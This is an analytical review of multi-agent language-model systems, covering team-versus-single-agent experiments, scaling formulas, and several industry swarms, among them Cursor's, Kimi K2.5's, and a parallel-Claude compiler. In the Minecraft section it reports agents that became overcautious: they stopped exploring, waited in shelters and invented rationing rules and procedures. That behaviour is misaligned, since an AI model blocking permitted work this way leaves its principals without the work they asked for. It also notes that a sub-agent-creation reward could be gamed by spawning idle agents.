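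He and colleagues then gave the same task to 16 copies of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. Without further instructions, the copies chose the exact centre of the map in 7,677 of 7,680 first moves. A second condition added one sentence to the instructions, telling the copies to make their first choice at random. A third group used Bayesian optimisation, a conventional algorithm that estimates the landscape from the points seen so far and selects where to search next.

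| | Copies, usual prompt | Copies, random first choice | Conventional algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which the group nearly reached the maximum | 25–54% | 62–76% | 91–99% |
| Average payoff in the last round (maximum 100) | 84–91 | 93–97 | 97–100 |
| Choices close to a neighbour's previous one | 77% | 86% | 74–75% |

The ranges cover three levels of difficulty. The additional sentence raised the average payoff over all rounds by 9.4 points. The choice of network mattered much less. With random first choices, going from the longest to the shortest paths added about 2.3 points, and with the usual prompt it had no clear effect. The benefit of shorter paths agrees with Mason and Watts. Lazer and Friedman had predicted that inefficient networks would do better on the more rugged maps, but He and colleagues found no sign of this.

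Shorter network paths helped groups earn more in the early rounds, but by the last round path length made no measurable difference to payoffs in any of the AI or algorithmic groups. The main measure, total payoff over 15 rounds, rewards early convergence. A research group that needs only one excellent result might accept a slower start in exchange for a wider search.

The conventional algorithm shows that heavy copying isn't harmful in itself. Its agents copied about as much as the language-model agents and ended just as close together, but usually at the best point. Their individual copying rates correlated with their payoffs at almost 0.9, compared with 0.25 for language-model agents with the usual prompt and 0.69 for people. The language-model agents seem to have imitated their neighbours' positions with little regard for the payoffs.

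Network density made little difference in the debate experiments. Choi and colleagues found sparse debate half a point worse than full debate for Qwen and half a point better for Llama. These results don't refute Lazer and Friedman, because a short question gives an agent little opportunity to explore, and one neighbour's answer already covers the whole problem. The map experiment is also inconclusive, since it used a single model and a task with only two dimensions.

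When copies communicate may matter as much as which copies are connected. He and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Ethan Bernstein and colleagues in which groups that communicated intermittently could do better than groups in constant contact, because the breaks restored independent exploration. The copies in the map experiment had no such breaks, since they saw their neighbours' complete histories before every move after the first. But their random first choice served a similar purpose, and that single round of independent exploration was worth about four times as much as the best network.

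## When does a team beat a single agent on the same budget?

The experiments on communication mostly compared one group with another. A developer with a fixed budget also has to decide whether to use a group at all, since the tokens a team uses for messages could instead go toward a single agent's work on the task.

### The same tokens and the same tools

Suppose one agent solves 30% of a set of programming tasks, and a team of four solves 60% when each member gets as many tokens as the single agent had. The single agent could make four separate attempts on the team's budget. If each attempt has a 30% chance of solving each task and a test suite can identify working programs, four attempts would solve 76% of the tasks (1 − 0.7^4), which is more than the team solved.

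Unequal tools can make the comparison misleading in the same way. If one member of the team can search the web and the single agent can't, the team's gain may come from the search.

*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reprints an example in which Llama-3.1-70B solved 16.7% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, with one chain of reasoning and 20% with a debate between several agents. The debate solved one more problem out of 30. The figures come without token counts, but the budgets were unequal, because agents that read and answer each other use far more tokens than a single chain of reasoning.

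### Five ways to organise the work

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to isolate the effect of teamwork by giving every system the same tools and prompts and a matched budget. The first version, from December 2025, covered 180 combinations of model, benchmark and form of organisation, and the latest covers 260. The nine models include GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken.

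| Organisation | Who exchanges messages | Where the answer comes from | Average turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | nobody | the agent itself | 7.2 |
| Independent | nobody | an aggregator joins three outputs together | 11.4 |
| Decentralised | three agents, all with each other | consensus after three rounds of debate | 26.1 |
| Central | an orchestrator with each of three workers | the orchestrator checks and combines the results | 27.7 |
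| Hybrid | as in the central form, plus some messages between workers | the orchestrator | 44.3 |

The orchestrator is an agent that divides the work, assigns it and combines the results. The independent form is a poor substitute for repeated sampling, because the aggregator only puts the three outputs side by side, without voting on them or testing them.

The results depended heavily on the task. The table below shows changes relative to the single agent's accuracy, so +81% means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

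| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent team | Central team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent: questions for a junior analyst | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus: facts spread over several websites | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| Workbench: office tasks such as email and calendars | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software issues | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Terminal-Bench: tasks on a computer's command line | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
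| PlanCraft: making objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |

Decentralised teams did best on BrowseComp-Plus, gaining 9%, and on Workbench, gaining 6%. On PlanCraft, decentralised teams lost 42% and hybrid teams lost 39%. The average change across all benchmarks and team types was −0.3%. The SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench figures come from only 20 tasks each, so small differences there mean little.

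Records of individual runs suggest why the results for financial analysis and crafting differed so much. On a question about a merger, a single agent searched the news and then the company's filings, and covered neither in depth. A central team gave regulatory news, filings and the effect on operations to separate agents, and the orchestrator combined their findings. In PlanCraft, a single agent made a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing six blocks and crafting the wall. A central team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three separate agents. Only the crafting agent did necessary work, because the lookup is instant and every agent can see the inventory.

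The budgets were not as well matched as intended. Kim, Gu and colleagues state that every system used about 4,800 reasoning tokens per task, but their figures for successes per thousand tokens imply that central teams used about three times as many tokens as the single agent, and hybrid teams almost five times as many. The step limits also favored teams, since a single agent could take at most 10 steps, while three workers with three steps in each of five rounds could take 45. Because the teams had more computing, their losses are solid evidence against teams on those tasks. The 81% gain is weaker evidence for teams, because a single agent with three times the tokens could have read more filings.

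### The 45% threshold

Kim, Gu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all 260 configurations. It contains a rule for when additional agents help:

effect of more agents ∝ 0.040 − 0.236 × P

P is the single agent's accuracy, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect is zero at P = 0.17, which is reported as an accuracy of about 45%. Above that level, adding agents no longer helps. The conversion is only approximate, because the single agents' average accuracy is about 46%, and P = 0.17 is above the average, so it should correspond to an accuracy higher than 46%.

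Some of this is arithmetic, because scores can't exceed 100%. A team can improve on a single-agent score of 35% by up to 187%, but on a score of 63% by no more than 59%. The rule also fits later data fairly well, holding in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and 48% in its best team, while Gemini 3.0 Pro rose from 36% to 50%. But decentralised teams gained 6% on Workbench even though single agents averaged 63%, and central teams lost 19% on Terminal-Bench even though single agents averaged 34%.

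The statistical support for the threshold is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. The term behind it has a p-value of 0.004 if all 260 results are treated as unrelated. But results from the same benchmark are related, and a test that allows for this gives 0.105, which is not significant by the usual standard. Kim, Gu and colleagues call the threshold their most robust finding because another term passes the stricter test. That term shows that scores are generally higher where the single agent's score is higher, so a developer can't use it to work out when a team stops helping.

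The fitted model explains 37% of the variation in scores among configurations left out of the fit, or 41% with a different measure of the AI models' ability. A simpler version that uses only the AI model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%, so the detailed measurements of coordination improve the predictions very little.

The model does better at choosing a form of organisation. It picked the best of the five for 87% of the held-out configurations, compared with 20% for random choice. Kim and Liu (2026), in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a Google blog post about the earlier version, describe this as 87% of unseen tasks, but in the latest version the figure refers to new configurations on benchmarks already used to fit the model. When Kim, Gu and colleagues tried the model on three newer AI models, it predicted that hybrid teams would do best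 with all three and reach 56% accuracy. Hybrid teams actually reached 39% to 44%, and a central or decentralised team did best each time.

### How errors spread

Central teams made fewer errors of most kinds because the orchestrator compared the workers' results before combining them. Independent teams made about as many errors as single agents.

| Kind of error | Single | Independent | Decentralised | Central |
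|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent contradicts itself | 12–19% | 17% | 12% | 9% |
| Small calculation errors build up | 21–24% | 23% | 18% | 18% |
| The agent leaves out earlier information | 16–25% | 24% | 11% | 8% |
| Agents misunderstand each other or clash | none | 0% | 3% | 2% |

Hybrid teams had the most trouble with coordination. Misunderstandings and clashes occurred at a rate of 12%, and calculation errors rose to 26%.

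The paper's best-known figures on errors are its amplification factors, which estimate, from the records of the runs, how much extra work coordination failures caused. The factors are 4.4 for central teams, 5.1 for hybrid, 7.8 for decentralised and 17.2 for independent ones. They are not ratios of wrong answers. Independent teams failed on 63% of tasks, about 1.2 times the single agents' rate of 53%, and central teams failed about as often as single agents. The amplification factor had no significant effect on scores once the model took the other measurements into account.

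### Larger teams

In a smaller test, Kim, Gu and colleagues varied the size of the team from one agent to nine. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, decentralised teams peaked earlier, and central teams gained little beyond five. The number of turns grew faster than the team. For N agents, the fitted curve is

turns = 2.72 × (N + 0.5)^1.724

This gives 157 turns for ten agents, compared with 7.2 measured for a single agent. On a fixed budget of 4,800 tokens, the single agent would have about 670 tokens per turn and the ten agents about 30, which is barely enough for a sentence or two. The curve comes from teams of at most four agents, so the figure for ten is an extrapolation.

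Li, Gu and colleagues had one to eight copies of a model take turns adding messages to a conversation. Each copy read the whole conversation so far before adding its message, and after three rounds the first copy wrote the answer. With N copies, the conversation has 3N messages, and the copies read 3N(3N + 1)/2 messages in total, counting repeats. That is 78 messages for four copies and 300 for eight, so token use grows roughly with the square of the team size.

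With Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell steadily as more copies joined. With the larger versions, which have about 70 billion parameters, accuracy typically rose to a peak and then fell, although Llama's accuracy in logical reasoning dropped by 27 points between one copy and eight. On the AIME 2025 mathematics problems, a single chain of reasoning did far better than any of the groups. Li, Gu and colleagues attribute this to the argument being split up, so that no copy carries a long derivation from beginning to end.

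The long conversations might have confused the models even if coordination wasn't a problem, so Li, Gu and colleagues padded all conversations to the same length with neutral text. Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy in abstract algebra still rose from 61% with two copies to 73% with four, then fell to 65% with eight. The test had only 17 questions, each asked three times, so the rise was six answers out of 51 and the fall was four. Larger groups used more tokens in the main experiment, which could explain the rise there but can't explain the fall.

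A free debate in AutoGen, a framework for agent conversations, produced a similar pattern. Teams of four or five Llama-3.1-70B agents scored 75% in abstract algebra, while a team of six scored 50%.

Many designs change more than the number of agents. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds two agents and two feedback loops at each step, so a better score could come from the extra agents or from the extra feedback.

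Performance can keep rising in much larger groups, as it did in MacNet, which Chen Qian and colleagues presented in 2025. As Li, Gu and colleagues describe it, the agents form a network in which information flows in one direction, and each agent receives only local information instead of the whole conversation, which keeps the context from growing out of control. As the network grew to more than 1,000 agents, performance followed a logistic curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off. The curve doesn't show whether a single agent with the same number of tokens would have done better.

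### Parts that affect each other

Ilin and Richtárik (2026), in *Local Work, Global Progress*, studied a task whose parts can interfere with each other. Nine robots have to reach their goals on a 16-by-16 grid without hitting walls or each other. A plan's score is the sum of the arrival times, plus 100 for every collision and at least 100 for every robot that doesn't arrive, so lower is better. Three copies of gpt-oss-120b each planned the routes of three robots.

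In every round, the copies start from the same plan, and each proposes new routes for its own robots. Conventional software calculates an exact score for each proposal and accepts the best one. It also reports collisions, so each copy learns which of the other copies' robots are blocking its own.

Ilin and Richtárik counted the runs that ended with a collision-free plan whose cost was within 9 of the optimum. They compared the team with a single agent that planned for all robots, and with several such agents running in parallel. In the parallel setup, the software kept the best answer in each round.

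| Task | Team | Single agent | Parallel single agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 robots, 40 runs on two maps | 39 | 32 | 31 |
| 18 robots on two floors, 20 runs | 19 | 9 | 16 |

The larger task used six agents, and both floors had to meet their targets. The team took a median of 595 seconds, compared with 1,200 for the single agent.

These budgets weren't equal either. On the first map, the team gave 47 answers per run at a cost of $0.23, and the single agent gave 28 at $0.16. The single agent stopped only after 15 answers in a row without an improvement, so letting it continue would probably have added little. Restarting it might have helped more. If each run has an 80% chance of success, retrying each failed run once raises the success rate to 96%, at an average cost of about $0.19. This estimate is rough, since failed runs probably cost more than the average, but it suggests that the team's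 advantage with nine robots is small for its cost. With 18 robots, the single agent succeeded in only 45% of runs, so restarting it is a much less attractive alternative.

Ilin and Richtárik also prove how fast such a team must improve. If agents have exact information about how their changes affect the others, the expected gap to the optimum after K rounds is at most

(1 − α)^K × initial gap, where α = μ × q / κ

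Here μ measures how much of the remaining gap the agents can close by changing only their own parts, and q is the share of the available improvement that an agent finds in one round. The software sorts the parts into groups whose members can't interfere with each other, and κ is the number of groups. If all parts are independent, κ is 1 and the software can accept every improvement at once. If every part can affect every other, κ equals the number of agents, and the software can safely accept only one agent's change per round.

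On the first map, μ was 0.43, q was 0.66 and κ was 3. This gives an α of 0.09, which would guarantee that the gap halves about every seven rounds. With the same μ and q but independent parts, it would halve about every two rounds. If the information is inexact, the guarantee no longer applies once the gap falls below a certain size. The proof also doesn't cover cases where only changing two parts together would help, such as two program modules whose shared interface needs editing on both sides.

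Progress was faster than guaranteed because many changes that could have interfered did not. When the software tested every combination of proposals and accepted the best, search time fell by about 30%. Merging all the changes without a check was not significantly faster and made the plan worse in 32 of 185 rounds on the first map.

### Handing over approved work

*AutoSwarm* (Li, Li and Huang, 2026) organises several copies of an existing agent into a team, which a planning model chooses before the work starts. Each assignment specifies the expected result and the conditions it must meet. A supervising agent must review and approve the result before work that depends on it can begin.

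On 20 long programming tasks, each attempted twice, AutoSwarm's pass rate was higher than a single agent's by 10 percentage points with MiniMax-M3, 12.5 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 15 with GPT-5.6-Luna. The average gain of 12.5 points is five more passes in 40 attempts. Li, Li and Huang don't report token counts or costs, so these results don't show that the team wins on an equal budget.

They also tested GPT-5.6-Luna on 117 PlanCraft problems and adapted the four forms of team from Kim, Gu and colleagues:

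| Organisation | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| AutoSwarm | 74.4% |
| Independent agents | 70.1% |
| Single agent | 60.7% |
| Hybrid team | 52.1% |
| Central team | 48.7% |
| Decentralised team | 39.3% |

The three team structures in which agents exchange messages again did worse than a single agent. Independent agents, which had come last in the original experiment, now did better than the single agent, probably because they acted in one shared game, where any of them could finish the object and no aggregator had to join their outputs. AutoSwarm came first, but it solved only five more problems than the independent agents, and each was run only once, so their order could be due to chance.

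### Which tasks favour a team?

A task's difficulty is a poor guide to whether a team will beat a single agent. Kim, Gu and colleagues rate the benchmarks Finance Agent and PlanCraft almost equally complex, at 0.41 and 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet centrally coordinated teams nearly doubled a single agent's score on Finance Agent and halved it on PlanCraft. It matters more whether agents can make progress on their parts of the task separately. In Finance Agent, they can research different aspects of a merger in parallel, while in PlanCraft each crafting step needs the result of the one before.

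The number of tools may matter too, but the evidence is weak. Kim, Gu and colleagues conclude that teams suffer on tasks with many tools, but the effect is not significant once they account for correlation between results from the same benchmark (p = 0.205). Decentralised teams did better than a single agent on Workbench, which has the most tools (16), and centralised teams did worse than a single agent on Terminal-Bench, which has only two.

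When parts of a task do affect each other, the agents need to know how. Ilin and Richtárik repeated the robot task without telling agents about the other agents' robots, and only 2 of 20 runs ended with a safe plan. On the first map, all nine robots arrived in every run, but between one and five collisions remained. Each agent had solved its own part well, and in most of these runs no agent could see anything left to improve.

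A check before each handover can make a team useful even on sequential work. Without the supervisor's review, AutoSwarm's score on PlanCraft fell from 74.4% to 61.5%, almost the same as the single agent's. Its agents also divided the work differently from the central team that made the diorite wall. In one problem, a single agent burned its only log to make charcoal, then declared the goal impossible. One AutoSwarm agent first worked out the recipe, which required turning the log into planks, and the supervising agent then carried out the steps in order.

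## What limits the division of work among many agents?

AutoSwarm's supervising agent made handovers more reliable, but work that depends on a result has to wait until the supervisor approves it. Such delays limit how much a team can gain from extra members, whatever its budget. Two formulas from computer engineering describe this limit. They were developed for processors, so applying them to AI agents is an analogy, and the values used here are only examples.

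### Work that only one agent can do

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, applies to a job that includes some indivisible work. Let s be the share of the job that only one agent at a time can do. If a single agent needs one unit of time for everything, N agents need s for the indivisible part and (1 − s)/N for the rest. The speed-up is the old time divided by the new time:

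speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / N)

As N grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/s. Suppose a job takes one agent 100 hours, and 10 of those hours are work that can't be divided. Ten agents finish in 19 hours, a hundred in 10.9 and a thousand in 10.1. Adding agents can never bring the time below 10 hours, so a serial share of 10% caps the speed-up at 10. A faster model could shorten those 10 hours.

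Amdahl's formula can be rearranged as N / (1 + s(N − 1)), which is Kish's formula for the effective number of agents with the serial share s in place of the correlation. Both level off as N grows. The agents in a team of copies can both repeat each other, which is the limit in Kish's formula, and wait for each other, which is the limit in Amdahl's.

### Checking that grows with the team

Under Amdahl's law, adding an agent never slows the work. The universal scalability law, from the computer scientist Neil Gunther, also accounts for the time workers spend staying consistent with each other. Processors that hold copies of the same data must keep them up to date. Similarly, agents on a shared project must read each other's changes and check that everything still fits together.

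Suppose each agent spends time κ on each of its N − 1 colleagues, and write σ for the serial share. The job then takes

time = σ + (1 − σ) / N + κ(N − 1)

Dividing 1 by this time gives Gunther's law:

speed-up = N / (1 + σ(N − 1) + κN(N − 1))

The following table applies it to a 100-hour job with σ = 0.05 and κ = 0.001, so each agent spends six minutes on each colleague.

| Agents | Serial work | Each agent's share of the rest | Checking | Total time | Speed-up |
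|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 hours | 95 hours | none | 100 hours | 1 |
| 10 | 5 | 9.5 | 0.9 | 15.4 | 6.5 |
| 31 | 5 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 11.1 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.95 | 9.9 | 15.9 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.1 | 99.9 | 105 | 0.95 |

A hundred agents are slightly slower than ten, and a thousand are slower than one. Speed peaks at N = √((1 − σ)/κ), or about 31 agents, where one more agent adds as much checking as it saves in work.

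If a developer cuts the time each check takes to a quarter, the best team size doubles to about 62 and the highest speed-up rises to 12.4. Limiting how many others each agent has to check helps more. If every agent checks only five others, checking takes half an hour regardless of team size, and the speed-up approaches 18 as the team grows instead of peaking and then falling.

Both formulas treat the serial share as fixed, but in a real project it can change from week to week. They also leave out the possibility that agents undo each other's work.

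### One bug for sixteen agents

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, Anthropic, February 2026) describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. They produced 100,000 lines of code in two weeks for just under $20,000. The compiler can build a working version of Linux for three types of processor.

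The team had no orchestrator. An agent claimed a task by adding a small text file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git, the version control system that stored the code, forced the second one to choose a different task. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code, merged in the other agents' changes and uploaded the result. The changes often conflicted, but the agents resolved the conflicts.

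At first the work was easy to divide, because the compiler had to pass hundreds of separate tests and each agent could work on a different failing test. Once 99% of the tests passed, each agent tried to compile a different small open-source program. The agents then moved on to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, where every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Claiming tasks no longer helped, because there was only one task. Almost all of the work had become serial, so 16 agents achieved no more than one.

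Carlini used GCC, an established compiler that already handled the kernel correctly, to split the task. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the randomly chosen files were fine. If it failed, the program recompiled some of those files with GCC and tested again to narrow down the bug's location. Different agents could now find different bugs. For example, if 20 files cause failures and each of 16 agents isolates one of them at random, the team works on about 11 different files at once instead of one.

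Some bugs appeared only when the agents' compiler compiled two particular files together, so Carlini also had to search for such pairs. The method depended on having a finished compiler to compare with. A team working on an unsolved research problem has no correct solution to mix with its own, so it would need another way to test the parts separately.

Carlini tried only one team size, so the project doesn't show how much faster 16 agents were than one or four. Parallel work also added overhead. Every new session started with an empty context, and the agent spent significant time finding its way around the project. The agents often rewrote functions that already existed, so Carlini assigned one agent to merge duplicate code.

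More copies might not have improved the final result much. Late in the project, new features and fixes often broke existing functionality, and Carlini tried hard to fix several remaining faults but did not fully succeed. One stage of booting Linux on x86 processors requires code no larger than 32 kilobytes, but the agents' compiler produced more than 60. Carlini concludes that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities.

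### Cursor's planners and workers

Cursor, which makes software for programming with AI, has worked with much larger teams. In January 2026, it described a swarm of planners, workers and judges that built a web browser (Fortune, 2026). The developer told the programmer Simon Willison that about 2,000 agents ran at once at the peak. Cursor had first let agents coordinate as equals, but this failed badly, according to d3dev's *Cursor*, a summary of the company's own account.

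The browser swarm also had an integrator, an agent that resolved conflicts between changes, but it created more bottlenecks than it removed, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*. The swarm peaked at about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) per hour, so an agent that had to approve them all would have had about 3.6 seconds for each. Such an agent handles commits one at a time, so adding more workers only lengthens its queue.

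In July 2026, Cursor tested a new version of its agent system on SQLite, a widely used database program. The agents had to rebuild SQLite from its 835-page manual, without the original code or internet access. Lin explains in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that planners divide the goal into parts, which other planners can divide further, and that workers carry out the smallest parts. No agent both plans and writes code. Each agent therefore deals with one branch of the project and doesn't have to read everyone else's work, which reduces the checking that Gunther's law accounts for.

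Under this division, agents can still make the same decision twice. Sometimes two planners, unaware of each other, designed the same component differently. Cursor now instructs planners to settle design questions before they delegate, so that no two branches decide the same question. Other planners knew about each other and repeatedly reversed each other's changes. Agents now record decisions in shared documents, and code that depends on a decision refers to its document. A separate agent reconciles documents that contradict each other.

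Workers also changed the same files at the same time. They handled the resulting merge conflicts badly, usually overwriting the other agent's change or abandoning their own. Cursor now gives each conflict to a neutral agent to resolve. Conflicts were most common in a few large files that many agents needed, so workers can now report an oversized file. The system then blocks further changes to that file until another agent has split it up.

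Agents were also reluctant to change core code, even when it needed changing. Cursor now lets them break it on purpose if they leave a comment explaining why. Code that depends on the old version then fails to compile, and the agents responsible for it find the comment and update it to match.

Git itself was another bottleneck, because it relies on coarse locks that make agents wait for each other. Cursor replaced it with its own version control system, which peaks at about 1,000 commits per second, 3,600 times the browser swarm's peak. This figure measures capacity and not output, as a comparison of the old and new swarms on SQLite makes clear. Both used Grok 4.5, a model from xAI, for every role:

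| | Old swarm | New swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Commits in the first two hours | 68,000 | about 1,000 |
| Merge conflicts | over 70,000 before Cursor paused the run | under 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Main components of the program | 54, including three for the same query language | 9 |
| Share of test queries answered correctly after four hours | run paused before two hours | 80% |

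The old swarm made about 70 times as many commits as the new one, but most were probably wasted work. It had roughly one conflict per commit, while the new swarm had fewer than one for every two commits if it kept up its early pace. The number of conflicts therefore fell mainly because the agents made far fewer commits.

Cursor also compared the two versions using three other combinations of models. After four hours, the new swarms answered between 73% and 85% of the test queries correctly, and the old ones between 11% and 77%. All four new swarms later reached 100%. The old swarm that used Anthropic's Fable 5 for planning also reached 100%, but with 64,305 lines of code, compared with 9,908 for its new counterpart. For that combination, better coordination saved time and code but did not raise the final score.

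Cursor sells the system and measured these results itself. It compared two versions of the system, not different numbers of agents, and changed many things at once, so the scores don't show which remedy mattered most. Lin suspects that reviewers that saw different material or ran on different models contributed a lot, and that the swarm scales mainly because each agent has less to keep in its context, rather than because agents work in parallel. Cursor didn't test either idea separately.

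Dividing the work also reduced the cost, because cheap models could do most of it. With GPT-5.5 in every role, the run cost $10,565, including $9,373 for the workers. With Claude Opus 4.8 as planner and Cursor's Composer 2.5 as worker, it cost $1,339, including $411 for the workers. The cost also depended on how many tokens the workers used. With Fable 5 as planner, the run used fewer planning tokens than with Opus, but the workers used several times as many tokens, and the run cost more overall.

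### Fifty agents in Minecraft

A team can also lose time to procedures that its members invent. In autumn 2026, Y Combinator Labs, the research arm of an American start-up investor, and the start-up Olam Labs placed 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol in the building game Minecraft for three hours with the task of building a thriving civilization. The copies could exchange messages and keep shared documents, and the researchers assigned no leader or roles, according to Ámbito's *Resultado inesperado*.

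The group soon had a leader anyway. Berliner Zeitung's *50 KIs sollten eine Zivilisation gründen* reports that 46 of the other 49 agents sent their first direct message to Ada, the agent listed first in the directory. Ada received 616 direct messages during the run, or one every 18 seconds, and other agents asked for its permission before acting. Like Cursor's integrator, Ada could become a bottleneck for the whole group.

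Monsters killed 22 characters on the first night. Death was only a minor setback, since characters lost their equipment but returned at once, yet the agents became very cautious. After the third night, Ada told them to stop digging and exploring and to wait in lit shelters until they received a short, safe task. Food then ran short, and the agents created posts and rules to manage it. When one agent ate a roast chicken that Ada had thrown to another, the group held an inquiry and required rations to go into labelled chests. The word "throw" appeared in 7 messages before the incident and 125 afterwards, 85 of which were warnings.

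In the most widely reported example, four agents spent 11 minutes choosing a "sole fertilizer operator" for one piece of bone meal and one wheat plant. That is 44 agent-minutes out of 9,000, or about 0.5% of the group's time. The hours that agents spent waiting in shelters probably add up to much more, but the press accounts include no figure for them.

The researchers ran the test once, with one model, and did not repeat it with five agents or with one. The test therefore can't show how much of the procedure came from the size of the group and how much from the model's caution. The researchers did say, in Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’*, that the behaviour "felt similar to patterns seen while working with coding agents".

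### Training an orchestrator

Cursor's engineers wrote rules for each failure they found. The alternative is to train models to coordinate, as Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted. At the time, Anthropic's research tool used prompts that fixed the agents' roles and the number of agents for each kind of question. Epoch AI expected such prompts to disappear, much as training had made it unnecessary to tell models to think step by step.

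The most detailed public example comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes a model that learned to orchestrate up to 100 sub-agents. It learned this through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a high reward. Training changes only the orchestrator. The sub-agents are fixed earlier versions of the model, because a right or wrong final answer doesn't show which of them did their part well.

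The reward has three parts:

reward = a × sub-agents created + b × share of subtasks finished + success on the whole task

The first part is meant to keep the orchestrator from doing everything itself, a failure Kimi Team calls serial collapse. But rewarding the creation of sub-agents can encourage the orchestrator to start many of them without giving them useful work. The second part counters this by rewarding subtasks that sub-agents complete. The weights a and b fall to zero during training, so in the end only success on the whole task is rewarded.

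Kimi Team also limits the number of "critical steps" instead of the total number of steps. The critical steps in each stage are the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent. Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start ten sub-agents, each of them takes eight steps, and the orchestrator takes one more to combine the results. That makes 82 steps in total but only 10 critical ones. If one sub-agent needs 26 steps, the total rises to 100 and the critical steps to 28, so ten sub-agents give a speed-up of only 3.6. More sub-agents help only if they shorten the longest branch, and they can never reduce the critical steps below the task's serial depth, the length of the longest chain of steps that must follow one another.

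The company's own tests show these scores:

| Test | Single agent | Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp: facts that are hard to find online | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch: collecting many facts from many sources | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's own test, with tasks suited to parallel work | 41.6% | 58.3% |

On BrowseComp, a single agent that discarded old material when its context filled up scored 74.9%, which reduces the swarm's lead from 17.8 points to 3.5. Much of the swarm's gain therefore came from better use of context, which fits Lin's suspicion about Cursor's swarm. The budgets were also unequal, because each sub-agent could take up to 100 steps, according to Kimi's announcement of the model.

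On WideSearch, the swarm reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single agent, and the advantage grew as the target rose from 30% to 70%. This is a modest speed-up for a system that can use 100 sub-agents, but Kimi Team doesn't report how many worked on each task, so the efficiency is unknown. The results also don't compare the swarm with the same model following a scripted plan, so they can't show how much the training contributed.

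The 2026 survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* calls K2.5 the most openly documented industrial example of trained orchestration, but notes that outsiders can't reproduce the training from the published details. Moonshot raised the limit to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps in the next version, K2.6. Kimi's product page *Agent Swarm Capabilities* still lists a speed-up of 3 to 4.5 times, so the higher limit is not evidence of greater output.

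### Training agents among other agents

In Moonshot's design, the sub-agents work separately and return their results to the orchestrator. According to Understanding AI, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said in September 2026 interviews that the company sometimes trains models alongside other agents. OpenAI gives these models tools for messaging each other and encourages them during training to achieve goals together. They can then choose a structure for each task instead of following a fixed hierarchy.

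Brown called this behaviour "a very difficult thing to train". Earlier reasoning models had learned to work alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. He attributed the progress since then mainly to more general and more powerful models and did not explain what else had changed. To separate the effect of the new training from that of a better model, researchers would need to compare two versions of one model, one trained with other agents and one without, on the same tasks and in teams of the same size. Brown's account of OpenAI's training does not include such a comparison.

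## Do very large groups solve harder problems or only work faster?

Training agents to cooperate and running thousands of them are both expensive. A developer may accept the cost to get an answer sooner, but a larger group is worth far more if it finds results that a smaller one never would. Most tests of large groups end too early to show whether a smaller group would eventually have reached the same results.

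### Large groups under a deadline

Understanding AI reports that in Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 5.5, the biggest improvement came between one agent and ten. Adding more agents beyond that mainly made the work faster, and groups of 10 and 30 eventually caught up with a group of 100.

An earlier comparison shows only a small gain. On BrowseComp, the test of finding obscure facts online, a multi-agent version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered 86.57% of the questions and the best single agent answered 83.73%. Anthropic had corrected both figures for runs that found answers in unintended ways. The single agent already answered most of the questions, so few remained that could show whether a group can solve harder ones.

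*Agensh* (Zhan, Song et al., 2026) tested groups of up to 1,024 agents on ProgramBench, a benchmark in which agents rebuild an existing program from scratch. The agents can run a compiled copy of the program but can't read its code or use the internet, and hidden tests check whether their version behaves the same way. The study used the five hardest of the 200 tasks and gave every group six hours. All agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol with the same instructions, and they chose their own subtasks without an orchestrator.

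The average share of hidden tests passed rose from 19.3% with one agent to 20.7% with eight, 26.5% with 32 and 28.8% with 128. Eight agents barely beat one, whereas in Anthropic's test most of the gain came from the first ten. Only one of the five tasks, the document converter pandoc, was run with as many as 1,024 agents. On that task, one agent passed 33.9% of the tests, 128 agents passed 50.9% and 1,024 passed 55.1%.

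Going from 128 agents to 1,024 added only about four percentage points, although the larger group had almost seven times as many agent-hours available (about 4,800, compared with 700). It would have had more, but to reduce clashes the software started one agent every 30 seconds in the first hour and one every three seconds after that, so the last agent joined after about an hour and three quarters.

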